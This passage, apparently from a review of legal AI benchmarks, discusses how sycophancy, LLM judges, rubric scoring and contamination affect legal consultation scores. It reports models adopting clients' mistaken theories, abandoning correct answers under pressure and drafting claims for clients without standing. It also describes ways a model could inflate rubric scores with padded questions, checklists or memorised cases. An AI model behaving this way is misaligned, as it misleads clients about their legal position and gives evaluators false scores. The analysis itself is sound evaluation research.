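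The researchers chose both consultations to illustrate patterns they had seen in low-scoring sessions, so the cases show how legal sycophancy can happen but not how often.

### Four levels of sycophancy

*DLawBench* presents a taxonomy of eleven types of sycophancy on four levels, based on sessions in which models corrected facts poorly or scored low on Fidelity.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
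|---|---|---|
| Fact | The memo treats the client's belief as established, adds documents or witnesses without support, or arranges events in a misleading order | Merging two periods of employment into one |
| Rule | The memo develops favourable rules and leaves out defences, chooses the wrong legal theory, or confuses legal concepts | Treating a discretionary bonus as unpaid wages |
| Interaction | The model follows a dependent client's lead, fills a withdrawn client's gaps, or asks questions that only complete the client's theory | Asking for documents to prove that a job never changed, instead of checking whether it did |
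| Ethics | The memo leaves out the risks or raises false hopes | Suggesting high damages without adequate support |

The interaction level is especially useful because it covers errors made before the memo is written. If a model's questions to Huang cover only the pressure from the factory, they will never bring out the application for work-injury recognition, and the memo may still follow reasonably from what Huang said.

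The taxonomy is too broad, however, to serve as a definition. A model can confuse two concepts or misorder events without being sycophantic. For example, Olmo's tenfold overstatement of Huang's settlement makes the factory look more generous and hurts Huang's case, so it was a mistake rather than sycophancy. To show that errors come from sycophancy, researchers would have to count how many favour the client and how many do not. If the errors were ordinary mistakes, a good number should go each way.

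### Drafting claims that should not be filed

In the drafting task in *PLawBench*, the model has to write a statement of claim for a plaintiff or a statement of defence for a defendant, instead of giving advice. In each of the 40 questions, the client tells a disorganised story that includes unreasonable demands, wrong legal terms and misleading details. The stories average 2,574 characters.

Shi and colleagues found that some models followed the client's instructions even when the client had no standing (the right to bring the claim) or had chosen the wrong court. They call this "blind compliance". In their review of 183 low-scoring documents, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen3-Max were more prone to it than GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.0, which made fewer errors about who could sue. All six models were weak at checking whether the court had jurisdiction.

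All of the 24 models except the small Qwen-8B scored lower for plaintiffs than for defendants, with an average gap of about 13 percentage points.

| Model | Plaintiff's claim | Defendant's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 63.84% | 68.42% |
| GPT-5 | 61.05% | 76.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.54% | 68.01% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.33% | 57.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.43% | 48.52% |
| Kimi-K2 | 41.78% | 55.54% |

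Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of legal judgment, because a plaintiff's lawyer has to notice procedural flaws unprompted. But if blind compliance were the main cause, the most compliant models should have the widest gaps. DeepSeek-V3.2 makes more errors about standing than Claude Opus 4.5, yet it has one of the narrowest gaps, at four points, compared with 11 for Claude.

The two kinds of document also have different rubrics. A plaintiff's lawyer has to choose the court, the parties and the legal basis of the claim, then calculate the amounts. A defendant's lawyer has to answer a claim the other side has already framed, which may simply be easier.

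Going along with the client would also do less damage in a defence, because a defendant wants to hear that the plaintiff sued in the wrong court. A better test would put the same flaw in the plaintiff's and the defendant's versions of a case. If a model objected to the court when acting for the defendant but filed there when acting for the plaintiff, it would have shown that it knew the rule but failed to apply it against its own client.

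The task format makes the model more likely to comply. The prompt warns that the client may be wrong and tells the model to look for traps, but the model may output only the document. A lawyer whose client has no standing would say so before drafting anything, but the model can't advise the client or ask who else might have the right to sue. It can correct the name of the court in the document, but it can't write a good document if nobody in the story can bring the claim.

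### Giving way when the client objects

A model can also start with the right answer and abandon it when the user disagrees. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* tests this in three phases with 180 questions, mainly on US law. The questions include *LegalBench* tasks, original bar-exam-style questions, invented scenarios and contract clauses. At first, the models answered 60.0% to 68.9% of the questions correctly. The researchers then pressured the models without giving them any legal reason to change their answers.

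Across 6,305 interactions, the models abandoned initially correct answers in 62.1% of cases. On four-choice questions, 49.6% of the time they adopted the wrong answer that the researchers had planted. A model's initial accuracy did not predict how well it kept to its correct answers.

A model's resistance to one kind of pressure also did not predict its resistance to another. The model that best withstood users who claimed to be attorneys changed its answer on 70.7% of the questions when the user simply disagreed. The model that ranked second-safest on a score weighted towards claims of authority kept its answer through a series of challenges on fewer than 7% of the questions. Few clients can claim to be attorneys, but anyone can say "I don't think that's right", so a test that used only claims of authority would miss the more common risk.

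*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found lower rates outside law. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, and explicit false claims changed 15–34%. The two studies used different models, questions and forms of pressure, so the comparison doesn't show that models change their answers more readily on legal questions. The models in the legal study also got about a third of the questions wrong at first, so some of their correct answers may have been little more than guesses, which are easy to give up.

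Models can defer to documents as well as to people. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on legal texts with misleading changes, such as a different effective date or scope. Although the prompt allowed the models to disregard a text that seemed misleading, they still tended to rely on it over what they had learned, and larger models did so more. This differs from legal sycophancy because the model defers to an apparent authority whether or not the text helps the client.

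Giving way to an objection also differs from accepting a story at the outset. A model that abandons a correct answer probably knew the law, so ignorance is a less likely explanation there than when a model leaves a client's mistaken belief uncorrected in *DLawBench*. In the performance-pay dispute, the client never had to object, because Claude Opus 4.6 adopted the client's theory from the start. A test of whether models keep their answers when challenged would not detect that failure, and might even give the model a good score for keeping its wrong advice.

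A model also shouldn't always stand firm when a client objects, because the client may be adding a fact. If Huang replied to the memo, "But the agreement has to be illegal", the advice should stay the same. But if he said that the factory's manager had threatened to withhold medical treatment, the model should ask about the threat and reconsider whether coercion could be proved. *DLawBench* can't test this because the consultation ends when the model submits its memo. Adding a turn in which the client reads the memo and objects would show whether a model that had corrected the client's theory could also defend the correction.

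## Turning a consultation into a score

A consultation produces a transcript and, in some benchmarks, a memo. To score these, researchers decide what earns credit, have a person or a model check whether the answer earned it, and choose a rule for adding up the results. These choices can change a score by more than the gap between two models ranked next to each other.

### Points earned over points available

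In *PLawBench*, an LLM judge marks the model's list of questions against the rubric, and the score is a simple proportion:

Scoring rate = points earned / points available

Suppose the rubric for the farmer's case had three questions: what the document said about the cornstalks (three points), whether anyone saw Chen take them (two points), and the price per bundle (one point). A model that asked about the document and the price would earn four of the six points, or 67%. A model that asked about witnesses and the price would earn 50% without asking what the document said, which is the fact that decides the case. If the first model also asked whether the farmer was hiding something, the three-point penalty for vague suspicion would cut its score to 17%.

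The judge can also award part of an item's points. If an item calls for police records, hospital records and medical certificates, the judge decides what share to give a model that asks only about police records. Shi and colleagues use a program to add up the final score, because language models make arithmetic mistakes.

### DLawBench's five metrics

*DLawBench* scores both the interview and the memo, using five metrics that run from 0 to 1.

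| Metric | Formula | Where the judges look |
|---|---|---|
| Fact Coverage | facts the memo discusses / all facts in the case | Memo |
| Inquiry | required questions the model asked / all required questions | Transcript |
| Fact Resolution | facts the memo treats in line with the court record / all facts in the case | Memo |
| Issue Resolution | required legal points the memo addresses / all required legal points | Memo |
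| Fidelity | 1 − (unsupported claims / all claims in the memo) | Memo, checked against the transcript and the case facts |

The paper describes Fact Coverage both as whether the model collected the facts, which suggests checking the transcript, and as whether the memo mentions them. The formula uses the memo. If Huang tells the model the date of the disability assessment and the memo leaves it out, the fact doesn't count as covered. A fact does count if the memo repeats Huang's mistaken version of it.

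Elicitation is the average of Fact Coverage and Inquiry, and resolution is the average of Fact Resolution and Issue Resolution. For GPT-5.5:

Elicitation = (0.837 + 0.576) / 2 = 0.707

Resolution = (0.583 + 0.541) / 2 = 0.562

An average case has 12 facts, about seven required questions and about seven required legal points. At these rates, GPT-5.5 would mention ten of the facts and treat seven of them correctly. It would ask four of the questions and address four of the legal points.

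The leaderboard ranks 26 models by resolution and gives equal weight to the Chinese and US results. These six rows show how differently models can reach their scores:

| Rank | Model | Fact Coverage | Inquiry | Fact Resolution | Issue Resolution | Resolution | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.562 | 0.934 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.355 | 0.531 | 0.348 | 0.440 | 0.873 |
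| 9 | GLM-5.1 | 0.766 | 0.360 | 0.504 | 0.331 | 0.418 | 0.884 |
| 16 | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.420 | 0.268 | 0.344 | 0.877 |
| 24 | Olmo-3-32B-Think | 0.530 | 0.177 | 0.224 | 0.062 | 0.143 | 0.619 |
| 26 | LegalOne-8B | 0.202 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.268 |

Only three models, all GPT models, asked more of the required questions than Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, but Doubao made poor use of the answers and came 16th. GLM-5.1 mentioned 77% of the facts after asking only 36% of the required questions, so a model can pick up many facts without making the checks a lawyer would.

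Across all 26 models, elicitation and resolution have a correlation of 0.94. This is weaker evidence that better interviewing produces better advice than it appears, because part of the correlation comes from the formulas. A memo can't treat a fact correctly without mentioning it, so Fact Resolution can never be higher than Fact Coverage, and a memo that leaves out facts lowers both. A few very weak models also strengthen the correlation.

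The legal model LegalOne-8B came last, which *DLawBench* takes as a sign that legal specialization alone is not enough for consultation. But LegalOne-8B is also much smaller than the leading models, and the researchers score an empty or failed memo as zero. If its finished memos were as well supported as Olmo's, its Fidelity score of 0.268 would mean that more than half of its consultations ended without a usable memo. It may therefore have ranked last more because it struggled with a long, structured task than because it lacked legal knowledge. In *LexPilot*, where it only had to read a conversation and respond, it was better than several larger models at deciding whether to ask a question.

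Fidelity is more lenient than its name suggests. The judges accept support from the case facts as well as from the transcript, so a lucky guess about something the client never mentioned can count as supported. They also ignore citations of statutes, so an invented law doesn't lower the score. And because Fidelity is a proportion, padding a memo with supported claims improves it. A memo with two unsupported claims out of ten scores 0.80, and adding ten supported claims raises the score to 0.90.

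### What a question rubric rewards

In *DLawBench*, every required question counts equally, and the model either gets credit for it or doesn't. In the inheritance case, asking whether the will is the original earns as much credit as asking who paid the 5,000 yuan in funeral benefits, which nobody disputes. *PLawBench* handles this better by using three levels of weight. Some *DLawBench* items also combine several questions. The item about Zhang A's two cash payments covers everything from bank withdrawals to witnesses, so the judge has to decide how much of this a model must ask about to get the single point.

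Other items are not questions for a client. In the US case about the restraining order, the six items include subpoenaing phone records and deposing police officers (questioning them under oath). A lawyer would normally do these things after filing a lawsuit, but a model gets credit only if it brings them up during the first consultation. All 26 models scored lower on Inquiry in US cases than in Chinese ones. Unsuitable items could be part of the reason, but US cases also have more required questions on average (8.5 compared with 6.6) for the same ten turns.

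#### Long lists and checklists

This kind of rubric gives a model credit for asking a question, whether or not it gets any information in return. In *PLawBench*, the average case has about nine scored questions, but the prompt requires the model to list at least 25. For each scored question, the judge looks for the best match in the model's list. The other questions lower the score only if they incur a penalty, and the printed instructions to the judge describe only items that add points.

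Suppose one model asks ten questions and matches six of nine equally weighted items, while another asks 25 questions and matches eight. The scoring rate is 67% for the first and 89% for the second, even though 17 of the second model's questions matched nothing. *InsufficiencyBench*'s F2 score, which also penalizes unnecessary questions, would be nearly the same for both, at 0.65 and 0.66. A client who doesn't want to answer many questions might well prefer the first model.

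*DLawBench* limits the number of turns but states no limit on the number of questions in a turn. A model could send a dozen questions in one message and get Inquiry credit for all of them, even though the simulated client's short replies would leave most unanswered. This would help less on the other metrics, because the memo needs facts that unanswered questions don't provide.

| Benchmark | Limit on questions | What a useless question costs |
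|---|---|---|
| *PLawBench* | At least 25 in a single list (10 to 25 in the released version) | Nothing, unless it incurs a penalty |
| *DLawBench* | Ten turns, with no stated limit per turn | Part or all of a turn |
| *LeCoDe* | Ten, one at a time | One of the ten |
| *LexPilot*, verdict task | Three | One of the three |
| *Factual State Discovery Benchmark* | 50 | One of the 50 |

A model could also raise its score by using a standard checklist. In almost any inheritance dispute, it could ask for the original will, the dates of any marriages, the property registration and the bank records without paying attention to the client's story. Lawyers use checklists too, for good reason, but noticing that a particular client's dates don't fit requires listening to the client. Researchers could measure the problem by writing one checklist for each type of case, scoring it as if a model had produced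 it, and publishing the result beside the models' scores. In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) recommends similar tests for LLM judges, such as checking that padding an answer doesn't raise its score.

### Partial credit and all-pass grading

A model with a high average score can still regularly miss something essential. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* shows this by scoring the same answers in two ways. It tests AI agents that can search case law and the web, and it gives them the facts in each question. In one question, a haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers, the compressors fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The agent has to say whether the haulage company can stop paying the finance company that owns the trailers.

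The rubrics average 9.35 items each and list only what a correct answer must contain. Partial credit gives the agent the weighted points for the items its answer satisfies, while all-pass grading requires the answer to satisfy every item. Claude Opus 5 earned 90.58% of the weighted points but passed only 115 of the 208 test questions (55.29%).

A gap this large is unsurprising when rubrics are long. If an answer has ten required items and the model gets each one right 94% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all ten right is:

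0.94¹⁰ = 0.54

A model that gets 94% of the items right would still fail almost half of the questions. At 90.58% per item, the same calculation gives a pass rate of only 37%. Claude Opus 5's higher pass rate suggests that its mistakes are concentrated in some questions, leaving more of the others free of error.

Vals AI treats all-pass as the main score because a partly correct legal answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one. It may seem sound while leaving out a critical point. That is a good argument when a client will act on the answer without a lawyer's review. But all-pass grading would not work well with the current consultation rubrics, because they include many minor items and nearly every model would score close to zero. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 57.6% chance of asking each of seven required questions in *DLawBench*, it would ask all seven in about 2% of cases.

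All-pass grading also magnifies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly failed 3% of satisfied items would reject 26% of perfect answers graded on ten items. Vals AI's judge, GPT-5.4, disagrees with the majority of three human experts about 13% of the time. Some of those disagreements must favour the model, so the true pass rates could be noticeably higher or lower than the published ones.

In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, an answer to an exam-style case passes if it earns at least 50 of 100 points, as in the German state examinations. An answer with a fatal error can still pass if it earns enough points elsewhere. Nagl cites a Polish study in which an examination committee gave three judgments written by language models 8 to 37 points out of 100, failing them for fundamental errors. An LLM judge with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the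 same judgments 85 to 90.

For consultations, a better compromise might be to require only the decisive questions and give partial credit for the rest. A model that never asked about the farmer's document would then fail the case, however well it asked about witnesses and prices. The three-point items in *PLawBench* already identify such questions, so it would be easy to report how often a model asks all of them.

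Scores also depend on how strictly the judge applies the rubric. *LegalScope* (2026), which compares models' legal reasoning on exams and real cases, went through three versions of its rubric. The first, a checklist, gave so many high scores that it hardly separated the answers. The second was stricter but took off too much for ordinary omissions, so the final version falls between the two. A reader who doesn't know how demanding the rubric is can therefore learn little about absolute quality from a score of 0.562.

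### Checking the LLM judge

Before choosing a judge, Shi and colleagues tested three candidates in a pilot study. For the consultation task, four models answered 20 questions each, and at least three legal experts scored every answer. The researchers calculated the correlation between each candidate's scores and the experts'. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

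| Candidate judge | Consultation | Case analysis | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.469 | 0.814 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.847 | 0.614 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 0.861 | 0.809 | 0.715 |

GPT-5.1 was the best judge of case analysis but by far the worst of consultations, so researchers need to validate a judge on each task separately. Shi and colleagues chose Gemini as their judge. Its correlation of 0.861 on consultations is about as high as anyone could expect, because individual experts' scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 with the experts' average, which included their own scores.

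The correlation is better evidence for the ranking of models than for their scores. A judge that scored every answer ten points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. GPT-5.2's 79.57% could therefore be too high or too low even if its first place is correct. Gemini, the judge, was also one of the 24 models in the test, so it marked its own answers. Any favouritism was not enough to put it first in consultation, but a judge from another company would have been safer.

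#### Three judges instead of one

To guard against favouritism, *DLawBench* uses a panel of three judges, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and excludes any judge from the same company as the model under test. The score is the median when there are three judges and the mean when there are two. Using the median limits the effect of one unusually strict or lenient judge. For example, if two judges give full credit and the third gives none, the median is 1, while the mean would be 0.67.

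The researchers recalculated the three-judge scores with the mean to check how much this choice matters. More than half of the Inquiry and Issue Resolution scores for single consultations changed by over 0.05, and Issue Resolution changed by 0.038 on average. Many of these changes would cancel out over hundreds of cases. But the models ranked fifth to eighth are within 0.016 of each other on Issue Resolution, and they alternate between two-judge and three-judge scoring, so their order means little.

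Recusal also gives the remaining judges more influence. GPT-5.1, which judged consultations so badly in Shi and colleagues' pilot, has half the influence whenever the panel scores a Claude or Gemini model. The tasks differ, since GPT-5.1 had to award partial credit in the pilot but only has to choose between 0 and 1 for *DLawBench*'s Inquiry metric. Still, agreement figures for each judge would be useful alongside those for the panel.

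#### Agreement and kappa

Ten legal experts checked the panel's verdicts on 422 rubric items from 40 consultations, with three experts assigned to each consultation. The panel matched the experts' majority verdict on 95.5% of the items.

A high percentage can be misleading, however. Suppose a weak model asked only 10 of 100 required questions. A judge that marked every question as missing would be right about 90 of them without reading the transcript. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

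kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the judge and the expert each passed their usual number of items but chose them at random. For the judge that fails everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is 0. If a judge and an expert each pass 40 of 100 items, and agree on 35 passes and 55 failures, observed agreement is again 0.90, but chance agreement is (0.4 × 0.4) + (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.52, so kappa is 0.38/0.48 = 0.79.

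The average kappa between the panel and the experts was 0.848 for both the required questions and the required legal points. Between pairs of experts, it was 0.792 for questions and 0.753 for legal points. The panel therefore seems to have applied the two rubrics about as consistently as a lawyer would.

They don't show that the panel was better than a lawyer. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict on 89.4% of the items, compared with 95.5% for the panel, but Nagl warns that such comparisons are rarely like for like, because researchers compare the judge with a majority of experts and the experts with one another. A majority is easier to agree with because it removes many individual mistakes. If each expert were independently right about 94.4% of the items, two experts would agree 89.4% of the time, while a fourth expert of the same quality would match the majority of the other three about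 93.6% of the time. On those assumptions, the panel's advantage over a single expert is about two points.

The experts may also have seen the panel's verdicts before giving their own, since *DLawBench* describes the check as verification of those verdicts. If so, the agreement figures are probably too high, because graders tend to move towards a grade they have already seen. The check covered only Inquiry and Issue Resolution. Fact Coverage, Fact Resolution and Fidelity have no published human check, although Fact Resolution makes up half of the score used for ranking.

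### Agreement on a flawed rubric

When an expert and an LLM judge mark an answer against the same rubric, their agreement shows only that they read the rubric in the same way, not that its criteria are reasonable. For example, both could agree that a model never mentioned deposing the police officers, even though mentioning this would be an odd thing to require at a first meeting.

A rubric can also be incomplete. The 15 required questions in the inheritance case don't cover whether the father made a later will, which could override the one from 2016. The issue may not have come up in court, but a lawyer meeting Zhang A for the first time wouldn't know that. A model that asked about a later will would get no credit, and even complete agreement between judges and experts wouldn't reveal the omission.

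One experiment that Nagl describes suggests that rubrics can miss much of what lawyers recognise as quality. Practising attorneys assessed answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three levels of quality. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they scored them with rubrics. The difference may be exaggerated, because the quality levels came from instructions to a language model and nobody had first tested the rubrics on graded answers. Pairwise comparison also wouldn't show a developer which question a model failed to ask. But as an inexpensive additional check on a consultation benchmark, lawyers could compare some pairs of memos without the rubric to see whether they prefer the higher-scoring one.

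Legal questions can have more than one defensible answer, and LLM judges may not recognise the less popular ones. Nagl cites a study of Thai bar examination essays in which the grading rules left a point open and three examiners disagreed about it. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the majority's reading, and none adopted the minority's, although it was also defensible. Taking the median of several judges' scores wouldn't help, because it favours the majority view.

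A memo graded with a rubric may also lose points several times for one mistake. If it treats Huang's settlement as invalid instead of revocable, it will probably also leave out the one-year limit for revocation and the argument about gross unfairness, and lose the points for each. German examination law doesn't allow examiners to count an error again in the steps that follow from it, but Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested for such repeated deductions. Researchers could test a grader by taking a good memo, changing only its legal theory and whatever follows from it, and counting the points it loses.

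## What the scores show about legal reliability

A legal aid office might choose GPT-5.5 to interview clients before they see a lawyer because the model came first on *DLawBench*. Even if the LLM judges marked every consultation correctly, that ranking would show that the model's help is reliable only under several further assumptions. The court record has to be a sound standard, and the model has to have worked out its answers instead of remembering them. The office's clients have to resemble the simulated ones. The model's score has to compare well with a lawyer's, and the points it lost must not include the mistakes that ruin people's cases.

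The researchers reject the office's conclusion. They write that *DLawBench* "can expose where models fail, but it cannot certify legal competence", and warn that a system could learn to do well with the simulated client without becoming a safe interviewer.

The paper is less cautious about low scores. It concludes from GPT-5.5's resolution score of 0.562 that current models are "far from reliable legal consultation". This conclusion depends on some of the same assumptions, because a low score can also come from a faulty standard or from test conditions that real users don't face.

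### What a court record can establish

A judgment records what the parties proved, admitted or left unchallenged, and sometimes only what the court assumed. In the restraining-order case, for example, a woman in Castle Rock, Colorado, repeatedly asked the police in 1999 to enforce an order against her husband, who had taken their three daughters. The police did nothing, and the girls died. She sued the town, arguing that she had a constitutional right to have the order enforced.

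The town asked the court to dismiss the suit before trial. When considering such a request, a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. The Supreme Court decided her allegations would not, so no trial court had to determine what the police had done.

*DLawBench* nevertheless treats eight of the case's 13 facts as undisputed. They include that she showed officers the order, that they told her to wait and call back later, and that an officer went to dinner after she filed a report at the station. In its entry on the abduction, *DLawBench* notes that the court was taking her allegations as true, but it describes these other points as "accepted" by the court.

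At a trial, the police might have denied some of this. A good memo would warn the mother that she needed evidence, such as recordings of her calls. But a memo gets credit for an undisputed fact only if it preserves the accepted version, so a strict grader could mark that warning as an error.

Using court records is reasonable because a lawyer has to advise on what a court will probably accept, and often never learns what really happened. Zhang A, for example, needs to hear that he may be unable to prove his cash payments. A court's findings after hearing evidence are probably the best standard available for that kind of advice. The annotators could make the standard clearer by labelling each fact as proved, admitted or assumed.

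The case also has a problem with timing. The mother opens by saying that she has contacted the office about a civil rights claim, as a new client would. Yet the facts include an appeals court's ruling that the officers were immune from the suit, and the rubric expects the memo to discuss the rule on dismissal. The list of required questions has the same problem:

| What the model has to ask for or do | Could the client help at a first meeting? |
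|---|---|
| Get the restraining order, including the notice to police on the back | Yes |
| Get the Colorado statute and its legislative history | No, this is legal research |
| Check the timeline against phone records, neighbours' statements and the children's last known location | Partly |
| Get dispatch logs, emergency-call recordings and officers' notes, and identify each officer she spoke to | She may know some names |
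| Subpoena phone records and police communication logs | No |
| Identify and depose the officers, dispatchers and supervisors | No |

A lawyer who asked the mother about everything she knew, but did not plan any litigation, might get credit for only two or three of the six items. A low Inquiry score on this case is therefore weak evidence of poor interviewing. The researchers print only one US case in full, but they have released the data, so others could count the required questions that no client could answer.

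### Whether the model already knows the case

Many American law students read about this lawsuit, *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2005. *DLawBench* leaves out the mother's name but keeps the dates and the statute. A model whose training data included the case could easily recognise it. The risk is widespread, because Supreme Court decisions make up the largest share of the US cases and the researchers chose them partly for their landmark status.

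Any lawyer who heard the mother's story today should think of *Castle Rock*, because knowing landmark cases is part of the job. But a model that remembers the whole opinion can write much of the memo without interviewing anyone, which it could not do for a new client whose case has no opinion to remember. The Fidelity score would not show that the model had relied on memory, because the judges accept a claim that matches the case facts even if the client never mentioned it.

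The *DLawBench* paper reports no check for contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the test cases in its training data. GPT-5.5's resolution score was 0.512 on US cases and 0.612 on Chinese ones. If its main advantage were remembering famous American cases, one would expect it to score higher on the US cases. But the US cases have more facts and more required legal points, so they may be harder.

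The scores on the US tort cases look more suspicious. All six models with published scores by field did better at resolution than at elicitation on these cases. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.531 for resolution and 0.385 for elicitation, whereas its resolution score was the lower of the two over the whole benchmark. The models may have memorized the cases, or tort rules may be so familiar that a model can write a decent memo after asking very few questions.

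Several tests could distinguish between these explanations. The opinions date from 2000 to 2026, so researchers could compare a model's results on cases decided before and after its training cutoff. They could also give the model the client's opening and ask it to name the case. The best test would be to change a decisive fact so that the published outcome was no longer correct, then check whether the memo reflected the new fact or the old judgment.

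Contamination will probably get worse, because the released data include the rubrics as well as the cases. In *There is no free benchmark* (2026), Guha, Zhang and colleagues explain that developers may train on public test data deliberately or by accident, yet academic publishers usually require researchers to release it. One solution is to keep the test sets private so that nobody can train on them, as Vals AI says it does in *About Vals*. But this also prevents outsiders from finding faults. The odd questions in the restraining-order case are visible only because the researchers printed them.

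### Clients and cases outside the test

The US cases in *DLawBench* all come from federal courts, but state law governs most evictions, divorces and custody disputes. They include 18 securities cases and 20 intellectual property cases, but there is no category for family law. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say the rankings are not universal evidence about legal reasoning.

Model rankings varied by country, and scores varied by area of law. Kimi-K2.6 ranked fifth on Chinese cases and 12th on US ones, while Grok 4.1 Fast ranked 21st and 11th. GPT-5.5's resolution score ranged from 0.231 in US privacy cases to 0.720 in US tort cases. An office that relied on the model's average of 0.562 could be far too optimistic or too pessimistic about how it would perform in the office's own field.

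Law also varies more from place to place than many other subjects. Guha and colleagues point out that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or doesn't, whether the patient is in Palo Alto or Tuscaloosa. The answer to an eviction question can differ between counties and change when the law does. A thorough test would therefore have to cover every county every year, which nobody is likely to pay for. The benchmarks from China, Singapore and the United States can show that a weakness exists in several legal systems, but not how large it is in a particular town.

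The test is also narrow because a *DLawBench* consultation has one client and at most ten turns, and the model cannot read documents or look up the law. Real clients may bring a spouse who tells a different story, or return a month later with a letter that changes the case. Simulated clients are also more consistent than people. But a product that can search the web might do better than the same model did in this test. In SG-LegalClarify, search raised the average score by about nine percentage points.

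#### Calm and distressed wording

The wording of a scenario matters too. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* describes an experiment with questions from *LegalBench*, which lawyers mostly wrote in professional language. The researchers rewrote each scenario in calm lay language, then rewrote the calm version to sound distressed. They kept the original instructions and scoring, so only the scenario's wording changed.

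For example, "the lessor failed to remedy the defect after notice" might become "I told my landlord the boiler was broken and he didn't fix it". A distressed tenant might write, "I've got two kids, it's freezing and he just ignores me!!"

The effect of wording on the three frontier models ranged from almost none to a significant decline in scores as the wording went from expert to calm to distressed. It also depended on the area of law. Distressed wording sometimes helped a model by emphasising an important point.

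This means nobody can correct a *LegalBench* score for lay users by subtracting a fixed number of points. Claude Fable 5's 88.56%, which put it first in Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* in October 2026, could be about right or much too high for a frightened tenant. The experiment tests only the effect of wording, since the facts should be the same in all three versions. A real tenant in distress may also leave facts out, as *DLawBench*'s Withdrawn client does.

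### No lawyers took the same test

It is hard to call 0.562 good or bad without knowing what a competent lawyer would score. *DLawBench* reports no score for lawyers, and neither does *PLawBench* (Shi and colleagues). *LeCoDe* contains real lawyers' consultations, but its key facts are the ones that clients told those lawyers, so the lawyers would score 100% by definition and can't provide a fair comparison.

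A small test of human lawyers would not cost much. *DLawBench* paid the legal experts who checked its judges about $40 to $60 an hour. At those rates, 40 ninety-minute consultations, memo included, would cost $2,400 to $3,600. Experienced lawyers might charge far more, but even a rough human score would be useful. If lawyers averaged 0.60, GPT-5.5 would look nearly as good, and many of its missing points would probably reflect the rubric. If they averaged 0.90, the model would have a serious weakness.

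Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) did include lawyers, but it tested legal research. Lawyers supplied by a US law firm answered 200 questions and could use any resource except generative AI. Three legal AI products and ChatGPT answered the same questions. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%. The lawyers scored 69% and the AI products 74% to 78%.

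These figures don't show that the products would interview clients better than lawyers do. Law firms wrote the questions, and the prompts indicated which jurisdiction's law to search. There was no client, and nobody answered follow-up questions, so the lawyers had no chance to discover a missing fact or correct a client's story.

The lawyers also wrote shorter answers, which Vals AI thinks lowered their completeness scores, but they received fewer zeros. For someone who needs reliable help, fewer complete failures may matter more than a higher average. Some of the products' failures, though, were technical and unrelated to legal skill.

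One question in the study accidentally tested a mistaken premise by naming the wrong jurisdiction, and Vals AI noticed too late to run it again. The lawyers and three of the four AI products spotted the mistake and applied the correct law. Vals AI excluded the question from the scores, and one example proves little, but future studies could easily include deliberate mistakes of this kind.

### Rare errors and real outcomes

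An average can hide failures in the cases that matter most. Guha and colleagues give a medical example of a model used to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall score was 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, but it scored 0.77 for patients without a chest drain. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis.

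A legal assistant could have the same kind of weakness. If it handles 95% of consultations well, the other 5% might contain small, random mistakes, or they might include almost every consultation with a client whose deadline expires that week. The average score would be the same in both cases, but the assistant would be much more dangerous in the second.

Most benchmarks are also too small to rule out rare but disastrous mistakes. If a model made none in *PLawBench*'s 60 consultations, its true rate of such mistakes could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. After 461 cases without one, the rate could still be about 0.65%, or 65 in every 10,000 clients. *DLawBench* does not count these mistakes separately, so its scores can't be used to set even this kind of upper limit.

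The harm an error does also depends on who reads the answer. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (2025) lists over-reliance as a risk for lawyers and the inability to assess the output at all as a risk for members of the public.

#### A test of first-contact help

Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested language models as a first contact for people with civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports the results for 23 models on 252 scenarios under the law of six US states. The models could search the web and ask questions. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and an automated evaluator graded the conversations using rubrics from experts.

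The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% of those for identifying a particular service, such as a local legal aid group. Most recommended a national directory instead. As a result, a tenant with a hearing on Friday may understand the law but still not know whom to call.

Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest overall score, 76.37%, although its lead over the next two models was within the margin of error. None of the 23 models reached 80%, the level Vals AI set for a dependable first contact.

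The test resembles ordinary people's legal problems more than a federal appeal does, but its users are simulated. As EconoTimes notes, the test measures whether answers met the experts' standards, not whether anyone found a lawyer or resolved a dispute. To learn that, researchers would have to follow real people for weeks or months after the conversation.

### Who publishes the results

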